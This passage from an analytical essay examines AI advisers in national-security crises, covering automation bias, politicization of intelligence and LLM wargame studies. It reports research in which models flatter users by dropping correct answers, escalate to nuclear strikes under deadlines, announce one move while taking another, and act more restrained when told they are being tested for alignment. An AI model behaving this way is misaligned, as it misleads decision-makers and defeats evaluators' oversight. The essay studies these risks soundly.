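Research on serving officers is limited and mostly measures their attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow on US military cadets' views of AI in war, and a later experiment by Lushenko within the US military. As Kahn and colleagues summarize the findings, some military groups trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative" view of how to use and oversee it. Officers who express caution in a survey may still accept a wrong answer from an AI when they are tired. Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with mid-career and senior officers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of intelligence analysts, ministers or heads of government.

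Experience may not protect officials. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make even obvious errors. Senior officials also differ from cadets in how much they know about AI. If the curve Horowitz and Kahn found applies to them, the most trusting would be those who have used a chatbot for a few months and feel they understand it.

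The task differs from reading intelligence in ways that could affect the results. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more likely to resist it. A commander usually reads a report before forming a view of the ship. In the easier rounds, participants could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft again, but a commander cannot see into a cargo hold. They worked alone, so the experiments could not show how an error spreads through a team, as it did on the Vincennes. The cadets risked nothing by being wrong, while a leader might fear blame for ignoring a warning.

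More time is the one clear advantage commanders have over participants in experiments with a ten-second limit. A commander with six hours can phone the analyst who wrote the report, but those experiments can't show how many would.

The experiments differ from the ship case mainly because everyone in them knew whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. In the ship case, officials learned of the chatbot's role only after they began to investigate. This may become more common. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as moving parts of sensing and judgment "deeper into the system." On the Vincennes, Rogers heard what a trusted officer said but did not see the altitude data behind it. In his first public account, Crowe also said the airliner was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran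 Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. A leader who receives a fluent report from a respected agency is in a similar position. Even a leader who is wary of AI might believe a chatbot's false claim, thinking it was an analyst's judgment.

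## How does political pressure distort intelligence?

Unlike the people who sorted aircraft in those experiments, leaders often have reason to prefer one answer to another. A finding can support a policy they have announced, embarrass them before an election or undermine the legal case for something they are already doing. Politicization means bending intelligence, or its presentation, to suit what leaders want to hear or have already said. It is much older than AI, but it affects how much people check an AI-generated report, because they look harder for errors in unwelcome news.

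### How leaders get the answers they want

The crudest way to distort intelligence is to change its conclusion. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, describes how General William Westmoreland reduced estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam in 1967 to show progress, over the objections of a CIA analyst. The scale of the enemy's Tet Offensive months later exposed the undercount. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, also describes a small case of her own. In Baghdad in 2005, a general who was about to brief the president sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks, and she printed what was left. Curlee thinks this kind of interference is the easiest to recognize and perhaps the rarest.

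Leaders can also ask leading questions. In January 2025 Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, asked whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed the question on, says its wording nearly matched the legal condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. One leading question does not force an answer, and in this case the analysts said no. But if leaders keep asking, and give more access to people who answer as they hope, analysts learn which answers leaders want. Such pressure is hard to prove because analysts who give way can tell themselves that they were persuaded.

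Officials can also distort intelligence without changing the analysis, by picking the reports that suit them. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office sent raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels. In July 2026 President Donald Trump gave a televised address alleging that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and the White House released raw reports to support him. The intelligence agencies had jointly concluded that China did not try to affect the result. According to Curlee, one of the released CIA notes had no date, authoring office or description of its sources, so readers could not tell how much weight it deserved.

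Finally, leaders can punish people for unwelcome findings. Other analysts who see this may avoid the subject in future reports.

Pressure from leaders is sometimes legitimate. Agencies make mistakes, some officials leak or obstruct, and a careful leader should ask, "How do you know?" A rough test is whether the leader would have asked the same thing about a welcome finding. Analysts can also slant reports toward their own politics. Warner (2019) notes in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*, an article in a CIA journal, that the literature has concentrated on pressure from the top.

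### Rovner's theory of public commitment

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies after overstating the case for a disputed policy to win public support. Intelligence is useful for making that case because it sounds authoritative and outsiders can't check it. But once a leader has made the claim in public, the leader's credibility depends on it, and opponents could use an agency's doubts as ammunition. The leader can no longer simply ignore those doubts and needs the agencies to agree or at least keep quiet.

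Rovner compares two disputes under President Lyndon Johnson. In 1964 CIA analysts questioned the idea that losing South Vietnam would bring down its neighbors one after another, and the administration ignored them. By 1967 opposition to the war was growing, Johnson was publicly claiming progress, and officials pressed the analysts over their estimates of enemy numbers. Johnson had much more to lose from an unwelcome estimate in 1967 than in 1964, though the war was the same.

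A more recent case, from June 2025, fits the same sequence. Within hours of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, Trump announced a total success, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *An attack on US intelligence*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) then estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months, according to media reports cited by Just Security. The estimate was preliminary and low-confidence. The administration rejected it and, Curlee writes, later fired the agency's director for damage assessments that contradicted the president.

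The theory rests on few cases, and commitment and belief are hard to separate. A leader may make a strong public claim because the agencies already agree with it. Leaders also have reasons to stick to public threats regardless of the intelligence, since backing down can hurt them politically at home.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the US destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. This attack is undisputed (U.S. Naval Institute, 2008). The next day Johnson said publicly that the patrols would continue and that US forces would destroy any attacker. He had therefore committed himself before the disputed events of August 4.

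Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), reconstructed those events in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, written for a classified NSA journal. On August 4, US Marines at a listening post in South Vietnam intercepted part of a message about three North Vietnamese boats. They sent out a highest-priority alert, warning of a possible attack on the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy. But the message named no target, and its key phrase, *hanh quan*, could mean either a military operation or a long journey. A Navy station in the Philippines thought the same message was about refueling, but it gave its report a lower priority, so the report went out two hours after the shooting had stopped. In fact, the North Vietnamese were salvaging two boats damaged on August 2.

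The destroyers' crews were expecting an attack, and they opened fire when brief contacts appeared on radar. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds. Sonar picked up the effects of the ships' own sharp turns, which the crews mistook for over two dozen torpedoes. Pilots overhead dropped flares and found no boats. Within an hour after the action ended, Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, reported "many doubts" and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning.

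Johnson approved air strikes on North Vietnam within three hours of the last shots, without waiting for the search. About half an hour later, NSA issued a translation in which the North Vietnamese seemed to report shooting down two planes and losing two ships. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs listed five pieces of evidence for the attack, and two of them came from this translation. NSA had wrongly combined two separate messages and had written "ships" where the field station had written "comrades." The intercept probably described the fighting on August 2.

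Hanyok thinks Johnson's reasons for moving so fast are not entirely clear. He notes that Johnson was running for election against Barry Goldwater, a well-known hawk, and had strong reason not to look weak. The planes took off about eight hours after Johnson approved the strikes, which was probably enough time for someone to compare the two translations or ask how the boats had reached the destroyers. Hanyok later calculated that patrol boats from the base NSA suggested would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles per hour, about 58 percent above their top speed.

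Hanyok also found that NSA's later summaries left out nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts, including those that showed the salvage work. He does not call this a conspiracy, but he believes the people responsible wanted to support the Navy's claim that the North Vietnamese had attacked.

In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, NSA's policy director, accepted that there was no attack on August 4 but denied that anyone had skewed the intelligence. He argued that the October 1964 chronology Hanyok criticized was for internal use, and that NSA had told its customers about its doubts, even about the word "comrades." He also argued that NSA was in no position to contradict sailors who said they had been under fire. One NSA manager recalled that officials in Washington wanted the intercepts for their own analysis and "weren't overly interested in what we thought."

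Hanyok and Giles agree that nobody outside NSA pressed it to confirm the attack. The distortion began when analysts fitted ambiguous messages to an attack they expected. Political pressure seems to have mattered more in Washington, where leaders who had promised to respond accepted the messages that supported a strike and discounted Herrick's doubts.

### Iraq's supposed weapons, 2002 and 2003

The NSA released Hanyok's study in 2005. According to New York Times reporting quoted by the National Security Archive, officials had feared it would invite comparisons with Iraq. Before the March 2003 invasion of Iraq, US and British leaders had months rather than hours to check the intelligence. They argued that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

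An Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball," who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile factories. Secretary of State Colin Powell described these factories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Some CIA officers doubted the source, but Powell did not hear of their doubts before the speech. The CIA did not question Curveball directly until 2004, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up. The public case for war also included the claim that Iraq had bought aluminum tubes for its nuclear program. Government specialists disagreed about the tubes, but Curlee notes that their dissents stayed classified.

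A US presidential commission that reported on these failures in 2005 "found no evidence" that policymakers had pressured analysts, according to the Arms Control Association. The analysts "universally agreed" that pressure had not changed their judgments, in a passage quoted in The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*. Charles Robb, a co-chairman, told reporters that the commission had examined every published allegation of undue influence and found "absolutely no instance" of it, RFE/RL reported. But the commission also said that analysts worked in an environment that did not encourage skepticism.

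The finding warrants caution. Few analysts would readily admit to having changed a judgment under pressure. Carnegie Endowment (2005) criticized the commission for not mentioning a lawsuit whose plaintiff said CIA superiors had insisted on false reporting, though Carnegie accepted that the claim might be wrong. More importantly, the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, as SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* records. The Senate intelligence committee, which did investigate this, concluded in 2008 that some of the administration's public statements, especially about a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda, went beyond what the intelligence supported.

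British inquiries made a similar distinction between writing intelligence and presenting it. The Butler review of 2004 found no deliberate distortion in the assessments, but said the government's public dossier had dropped warnings about how thin the evidence was. The Chilcot inquiry of 2016 found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. It also concluded that Tony Blair's government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

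The inquiries into prewar intelligence on Iraq largely cleared leaders of ordering false assessments, but not of overstating what the agencies knew. The agencies were partly responsible for their errors. They already believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the push for war, as did the intelligence services of some countries that opposed the invasion. The US commission also found that the president's daily reports seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep him interested.

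### The United States in 2025 and 2026

The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments that combine the views of all the US intelligence agencies, gave the unwelcome answer about Tren de Aragua. In May 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting chair and another senior analyst. Trump had already revoked the security clearances of 51 former officers on his first day back in office, and Gabbard revoked 37 more that August. Losing a clearance can end a career, because people in this field can't work without one. The CIA also withdrew 19 finished reports, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, that its director said had failed the agency's standards of objectivity.

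In *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, a Reuters report from November, Banco and Landay (2026) cite two former officials and one current one who said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views. The officials did not say on which topics. The CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, and five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the Iran war. Gabbard's office also twice briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress, after the 2025 strikes on Iran and after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026.

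Some of this was a turf war between Gabbard's office and the CIA, made worse by staff cuts, rather than an attempt to distort any finding. But it still makes picking among reports easier. Morgan Muir, a former senior intelligence official, told Reuters that hollowing out the bodies that coordinate intelligence creates "little lily pads," and everybody can choose which one to listen to.

The administration rejects much of this. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's process, and Gabbard's old office said the number of assessments remained close to "historic trendlines." An intelligence official quoted in another version of the Banco and Landay story said the CIA had recently begun co-authoring some assessments again. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, has resumed briefings to Congress on election threats. The White House did not respond to Reuters.

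The administration says the firings are removing politics from intelligence. Its main example of politicized intelligence is the assessment, written in the last weeks of Barack Obama's presidency, that Russia had tried to help Trump win in 2016. Curlee accepts that a CIA review found real problems with the assessment, including a rushed timetable and the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. But a bipartisan Senate inquiry had endorsed it, and she argues that legitimate criticism did not require criminal investigations or lost clearances. Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, judges that politicization by Trump's side far outweighs any lapses by intelligence staff. He doubts that either side will persuade the other.

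The firings and revocations are well documented, but their effect on what analysts write is much less so, partly because an assessment that an analyst decided not to write leaves nothing for investigators to find. Curlee says the administration fired her in 2025 for being transgender, which gives her a reason to be critical. Reuters also quotes her, so its account is not fully independent of hers.

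### When the analysis is right and the leader ignores it

In *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, O'Neill (2026) argues that the failure at each stage of the Iran war lay in the president's decisions, not the analysis. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* provides some support for this. It says the CIA reportedly warned weeks before the strikes that hardliners could replace Iran's supreme leader if he died, and the agency's director reportedly called the options for regime change "farcical."

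Middle East Forum's *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War* takes the opposite view. It cites Iran's missile launches toward the base at Diego Garcia, which suggested that US estimates of the missiles' range were off by as much as 50 percent. It also says the agencies failed to predict attacks on industrial sites in Qatar and Oman. Both arguments could be right, since O'Neill writes about the president's choices and the Forum writes about Iran's weapons and targets.

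The agencies also kept producing unwelcome findings. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported their assessment that Iran had regained access to roughly 90 percent of its underground missile sites, after Trump and Hegseth had spent months assuring the public that Iran's military was "decimated." The case also shows that checking reports has limits, because a leader can ignore a correct one.

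The problem may be worse in China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* argues that Chinese officers hesitate to contradict the established line, so Xi Jinping may not hear the truth about his forces. If the military trains planning software on reports from these officers, its forecasts for a war over Taiwan could be too optimistic. The argument is plausible, but it rests on how the Chinese system is organized and on a comparison with Russia's misjudgments in Ukraine, not on any documented Chinese report. Some criticism does get through, including warnings about AI in the PLA's own newspaper.

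The same thing could happen in Washington even if no one censored the software, because a model that searches an agency's files can't find an assessment that an analyst was afraid to write.

### What AI changes

In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may hand leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis." Leaders know that human advisers want to please them and can allow for it. They may be less suspicious of software because it seems to have no reason to flatter anyone.

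But models do flatter users, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the model too eager to please. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested how three leading models of the time responded when a user disputed their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58 percent of cases. Usually this meant correcting a mistake, but in about 15 percent of all cases a model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Objections that cited a source were the most likely to cause this, which is worrying for intelligence work because an official can nearly always find some report to cite.

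*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 models with people giving personal advice. The models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments, participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and rated those answers as better. The research did not involve intelligence reports or national leaders, and the models are now old, so the 50 percent figure may not apply to current systems. Users' own preference for flattering answers is less likely to have changed.

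An official can also repeat a question until the model gives the answer they want. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes, the ship is carrying nuclear components" in 10 percent of attempts when the cargo is harmless. If each attempt is independent, an aide who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one false "yes." Suppose also that the model answers "yes" in 60 percent of attempts when the cargo is nuclear, and that the chance of nuclear cargo was 5 percent before anyone asked. A "yes" to a single question raises that chance to about 24 percent. If the aide was prepared to ask up to ten times and pass on the first "yes," it rises to only about 7.5 percent. The commander sees the same answer in both cases and can't tell which case it is without knowing how many times the aide asked.

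Even an honest aide who expects a "yes" may take each "no" as a sign that the question was badly worded, and try again. The new wording can also suggest the expected answer, so the real odds could be worse than in this example. Before the Iraq war, finding and promoting reports that supported the case for invasion took a whole Pentagon office. One aide with a chatbot could now produce a polished case in an afternoon, with no colleague involved who might object.

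In the interview *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, computer scientist Bryson (2026) suggests that leaders should always say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. She warns that a chatbot's stated source may not be what produced its answer, and that checking takes people and money. She also thinks there is no simple way to monitor whether a leader is using AI well, so powerful people need others around them who can hold them to account.

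There is a serious case that AI could reduce politicization. A model has no clearance or promotion at stake, and it will produce an unwelcome assessment if someone asks for one. An agency could put the same question to it in neutral, hopeful and skeptical wording, and treat a large difference between the answers as a warning. This test is much harder to run on analysts, who remember the previous question and know who is asking. Saved prompts could also show how often an official asked and which answers the official discarded, a kind of record that does not exist for the conversations among Johnson's advisers on August 4, 1964.

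But people with careers to protect still choose the model, write its instructions and decide which answers to forward. Officials could also change how a model answers all questions on a subject, which would affect every analyst who uses it. The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum orders benchmarks for "model objectivity," and their effect will depend heavily on who defines that term. The CIA's director also cited objectivity when the agency withdrew those 19 reports.

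Logs, too, are useful only if someone is free to read them and act on what they show. Curlee notes that the intelligence community's ombudsman for politicization works within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and so may have to report a complaint to the people it concerns. She proposes a direct line to the congressional oversight committees. That line could also cover logged prompts and discarded answers.

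## How do AI models behave in simulated crises with deadlines?

An official who asks a chatbot what a report means can go on to ask it what to do. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the model has misread the data, its suggestions will rest on the same mistake, whereas a human planner working from another person's analysis might question it.

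Researchers test how models respond to crises by putting them in charge of countries in simulations. Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, report that the models in that wargame could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. None of the later studies below included human players.

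### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The main evidence on deadlines comes from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They picked from 30 described options, which Payne ranked on a hidden scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). All-out conventional war was 100 and a limited nuclear strike was 450.

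The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level moves had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made them one to three steps more forceful than the model chose. Only that model was told about the accident.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. These figures may overstate actual strikes, because two of the options above 450 are threats to attack cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme option.

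No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The rules may partly explain this, since a player who backed down would have lost territory and received no credit for avoiding a war.

### What changed when a game had a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

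| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won, open-ended | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Average action, open-ended | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action, with a deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |

(The wins leave out games in which a model played itself.)

GPT-5.2 used much more force when it faced a deadline. It reached 450 or higher in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six open-ended games. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000, so it is probably real despite the small number of games. The average actions of Claude and Gemini hardly changed. Under deadlines, GPT-5.2 rose to the level of force that the other two were already using, so these games are evidence about one model rather than about AI in general.

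GPT-5.2's explanations fit the rules of the game. Waiting keeps other options open while turns remain, but a player who is losing on the final turn gains nothing by waiting. In a race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover." It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2's earlier restraint also misled its opponents. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It interpreted GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities and won outright. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games could have misjudged it in the same way.

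### Was it the deadline or the stakes?

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios. The open-ended games were about nervous allies and rising powers, while some of the deadline games were about survival. In one deadline game, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read that "all options must be considered" because defeat meant the end of the nation's independence. A model might escalate after reading those sentences even without a deadline.

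Three other results suggest that the deadline mattered for GPT-5.2:

- The mineral race said nothing about national survival, yet GPT-5.2 still peaked between 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. (The race was winner-take-all, which also raised the stakes.)
- Payne mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which he did not enforce the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison, but he does not say how many such games there were.
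- Jensen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 crises with no deadline. When they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, its rate of choosing nuclear threats or strikes rose by only about four percentage points. However, a multiple-choice question is very different from a long game.

A better experiment would change only the deadline in a scenario. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of risky behavior by AI agents, offers a model because it has 11 levels of deadline pressure, from no deadline to one that has already passed.

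Payne's deadlines also differ from those officials usually face. His models could think for as long on the last turn as on the first, whereas a government in a crisis runs short of time to check its information. Models handle limits on turns much better than limits on time. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had copies of an OpenAI chat model negotiate a job offer. With a limit of five to nine turns, the copies reached a deal at least 98 percent of the time. With a limit of four to six minutes, mentioned only at the start, they reached one 4 percent of the time. Reminders of the time left raised this to 32 percent.

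Very short deadlines can also remove the benefit of careful reasoning. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model's slower "thinking" mode made clearly better decisions than its fast mode when the deadline was 60 seconds. At 2.1 seconds, the advantage almost disappeared because only about half of the slower answers arrived in time. This matters much more for automated defenses that must respond in seconds than for a commander with six hours.

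### An alarming report inside the game

Of Payne's games, the first-strike scenario most closely resembles the problem of false intelligence. In it, a player read that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was in the final stages of preparing a nuclear attack. Both players seem to have received this same warning at the start, before either had done anything.

In one of these games, Claude noted that its background briefing called the intelligence on its opponent only moderately reliable, "with significant gaps," and reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. It first returned its forces to their starting positions, then escalated gradually and eventually won. In another game, Gemini wrote that the window for a preemptive strike was closing and launched an all-out nuclear attack on turn 4 of 15. By then its opponent, GPT-5.2,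 had been issuing final nuclear warnings for three turns, so Gemini was reacting to more than the original report.

A model can therefore notice a weak confidence level and take it into account, as a good adviser should. But these are single games, so they can't show how often any model would do it. The players also couldn't investigate the warning by asking for another photograph or questioning the analyst, so the scenario tested how they responded to a report they had no way to verify.

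### The same model can give opposite advice

GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies, with very different results. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 nuclear-escalation scenarios as multiple-choice questions. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and to make nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. In Payne's deadline games, GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher every time.

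Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, recorded the highest rates of recommended nuclear launches. Nine models each advised a country on the last move of a ten-round contest. The country's leaders expected to win, and the enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Asked in English, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch in all 90 runs, including 30 in which its side was already winning comfortably. The study shows how models can behave when the rules don't penalize a launch, but it can't show whether the deadline made any difference, because every decision came in the last round.

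Touchent mainly examined how language affected the models' decisions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when its side was ahead, but five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language.

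The language of Claude's written reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. In the winning scenario, Claude launched in 37 percent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in Japanese about an English prompt, and in 93 percent when Touchent told it to reason in English. The rate was 40 percent without any instruction about reasoning, so an instruction that looks like a harmless request for careful analysis more than doubled it.

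AI models often give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and shuffled the order of the options. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once would not see this variation. More consistent models are not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often.

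On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Real differences in nuclear policy may explain some of this gap.

### Making models less escalatory

Elbaum and Panter tested changes that any user could make. They reran a version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame, in which eight countries interact for 14 days, using a small model from the French company Mistral. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to write down ways of reducing tension before it acted cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

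They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging, especially since they deliberately chose a model with little safety training. But they tested only one model, and even the improved versions still escalated somewhat. Their scoring also treats less force as better in every case, so it can't distinguish good advice from timid advice. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model because of its restraint.

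Instructions can also make a model's advice more aggressive. An official who wants forceful options can ask for them, and models already tend to agree with their users. An agency that relies on an instruction urging restraint would need to lock it into the system and record any changes. Asking the model the same question several times and showing the leader all the answers would also help, because it would reveal how much the advice varies.

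### From games to governments

Payne's models probably played to win because the game defined winning for them. A real leader also cares about casualties, allies and what happens the following year. Advisers can suggest delay or a private message to the other side, but most of these experiments limited the models to a fixed list of options. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of answers on escalation, often to combine options or attach conditions.

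Models may also respond to signs that a situation is fictional or a test. Several refused when Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question became a move in a board game. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from about 21 to 7, and every model's average fell. An artificial game could therefore make models look either more or less dangerous than they would be in an operations room.

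Chupilkin tested several models newer than Payne's, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which suggests that newer models are still sensitive to wording. Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's deadline comparison on newer models, so it is unclear whether they would change as suddenly as GPT-5.2 did. The cause of escalation is also unclear. Payne suspects that safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance, but he can't inspect the training. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own wargame with AI players, say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source is unknown.

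Models may show different weaknesses in real events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the 2026 Middle East conflict as it unfolded, using only the information available at each point. The models reasoned better about economics and logistics than about ambiguous politics among several countries, and at first they expected the fighting to be contained quickly. That error would encourage too little alarm, but the models were forecasting events rather than advising a leader who had to act.

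Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform crisis response without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that use. He would instead use such games to find faults in AI advisers. Payne's results can sensibly be used this way too. They justify testing any advisory model both with and without a deadline, because a model that seems restrained in one condition may not be in the other.

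These simulations don't show that governments with AI advisers will escalate when time is short. Nobody proposes giving these models control of nuclear weapons, and a leader could reject their advice. Payne's games tested models in a crisis with no people involved, while the experiments on automation bias tested people who had an AI adviser but no crisis to manage. The missing experiment would give experienced officials an alarming report, an AI adviser and a deadline, and compare their decisions with those of officials who had more time or no AI.

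## What do public statements do before the facts are known?

In Payne's simulated crises, a model could announce one thing and do another without answering to voters. A human leader who makes a public threat or commitment and then backs down may lose support at home, an effect political scientists call audience costs. There seem to have been none in the Chinese ship incident of 2026, because the public learned of the planned boarding only months later. Officials who found the error could cancel the operation without retracting a public statement. The decision would have been harder if a spokesperson had already announced that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapon.

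### Why a credible threat can trap the leader who makes it

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side hopes the other will give up first. At every moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and backing down hurts a leader more the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who was only bluffing would be reluctant to risk that harm, so an adversary should take a public threat more seriously than an empty boast. Fearon suggested that democracies, with stronger domestic audiences, would be less likely to back down.

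The same cost can push a leader into a war. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) summarize the argument that a public threat can give leaders a reason to fight over something they otherwise would not have. If both sides commit before it is clear which is more determined, neither can easily retreat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg calls the mechanism a "double-edged sword" in his essay for *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014).

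The logic of Fearon's model, which concerns uncertainty about the other side's resolve, also applies to uncertainty about an intelligence report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that boarding a Chinese ship would do a president 30 points of political and diplomatic damage. Letting a nuclear cargo through would do 100 points of damage, and letting a harmless one through would do none. The president should then order the boarding only if the chance of a nuclear cargo is above 30 percent.

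Now suppose the president has promised on television to stop the ship, so that letting it go carries an extra penalty of 20 points whatever it is carrying. The promise doesn't change the evidence, but it lowers the amount needed to act. Boarding is now the better choice whenever the chance that the cargo is dangerous exceeds 10 percent. If the extra penalty is more than 30 points, the president does better politically by boarding even a ship that everyone in the room knows is harmless.

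*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), which fits a game-theoretic model to data on real disputes, estimates that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes but lead to more peace overall. That average is weak evidence about a crisis that begins with a false report.

### Do voters punish a retreat?

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises, because leaders who expect to lose support by backing down may avoid making the threat. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for them with survey experiments. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to send troops and then didn't. The empty threat lowered support for the president by about 16 percentage points, although the United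 States stayed out in both versions. Of those who disapproved, 72 percent objected to the president "saying one thing and doing another." Support fell further when the president had escalated more before retreating.

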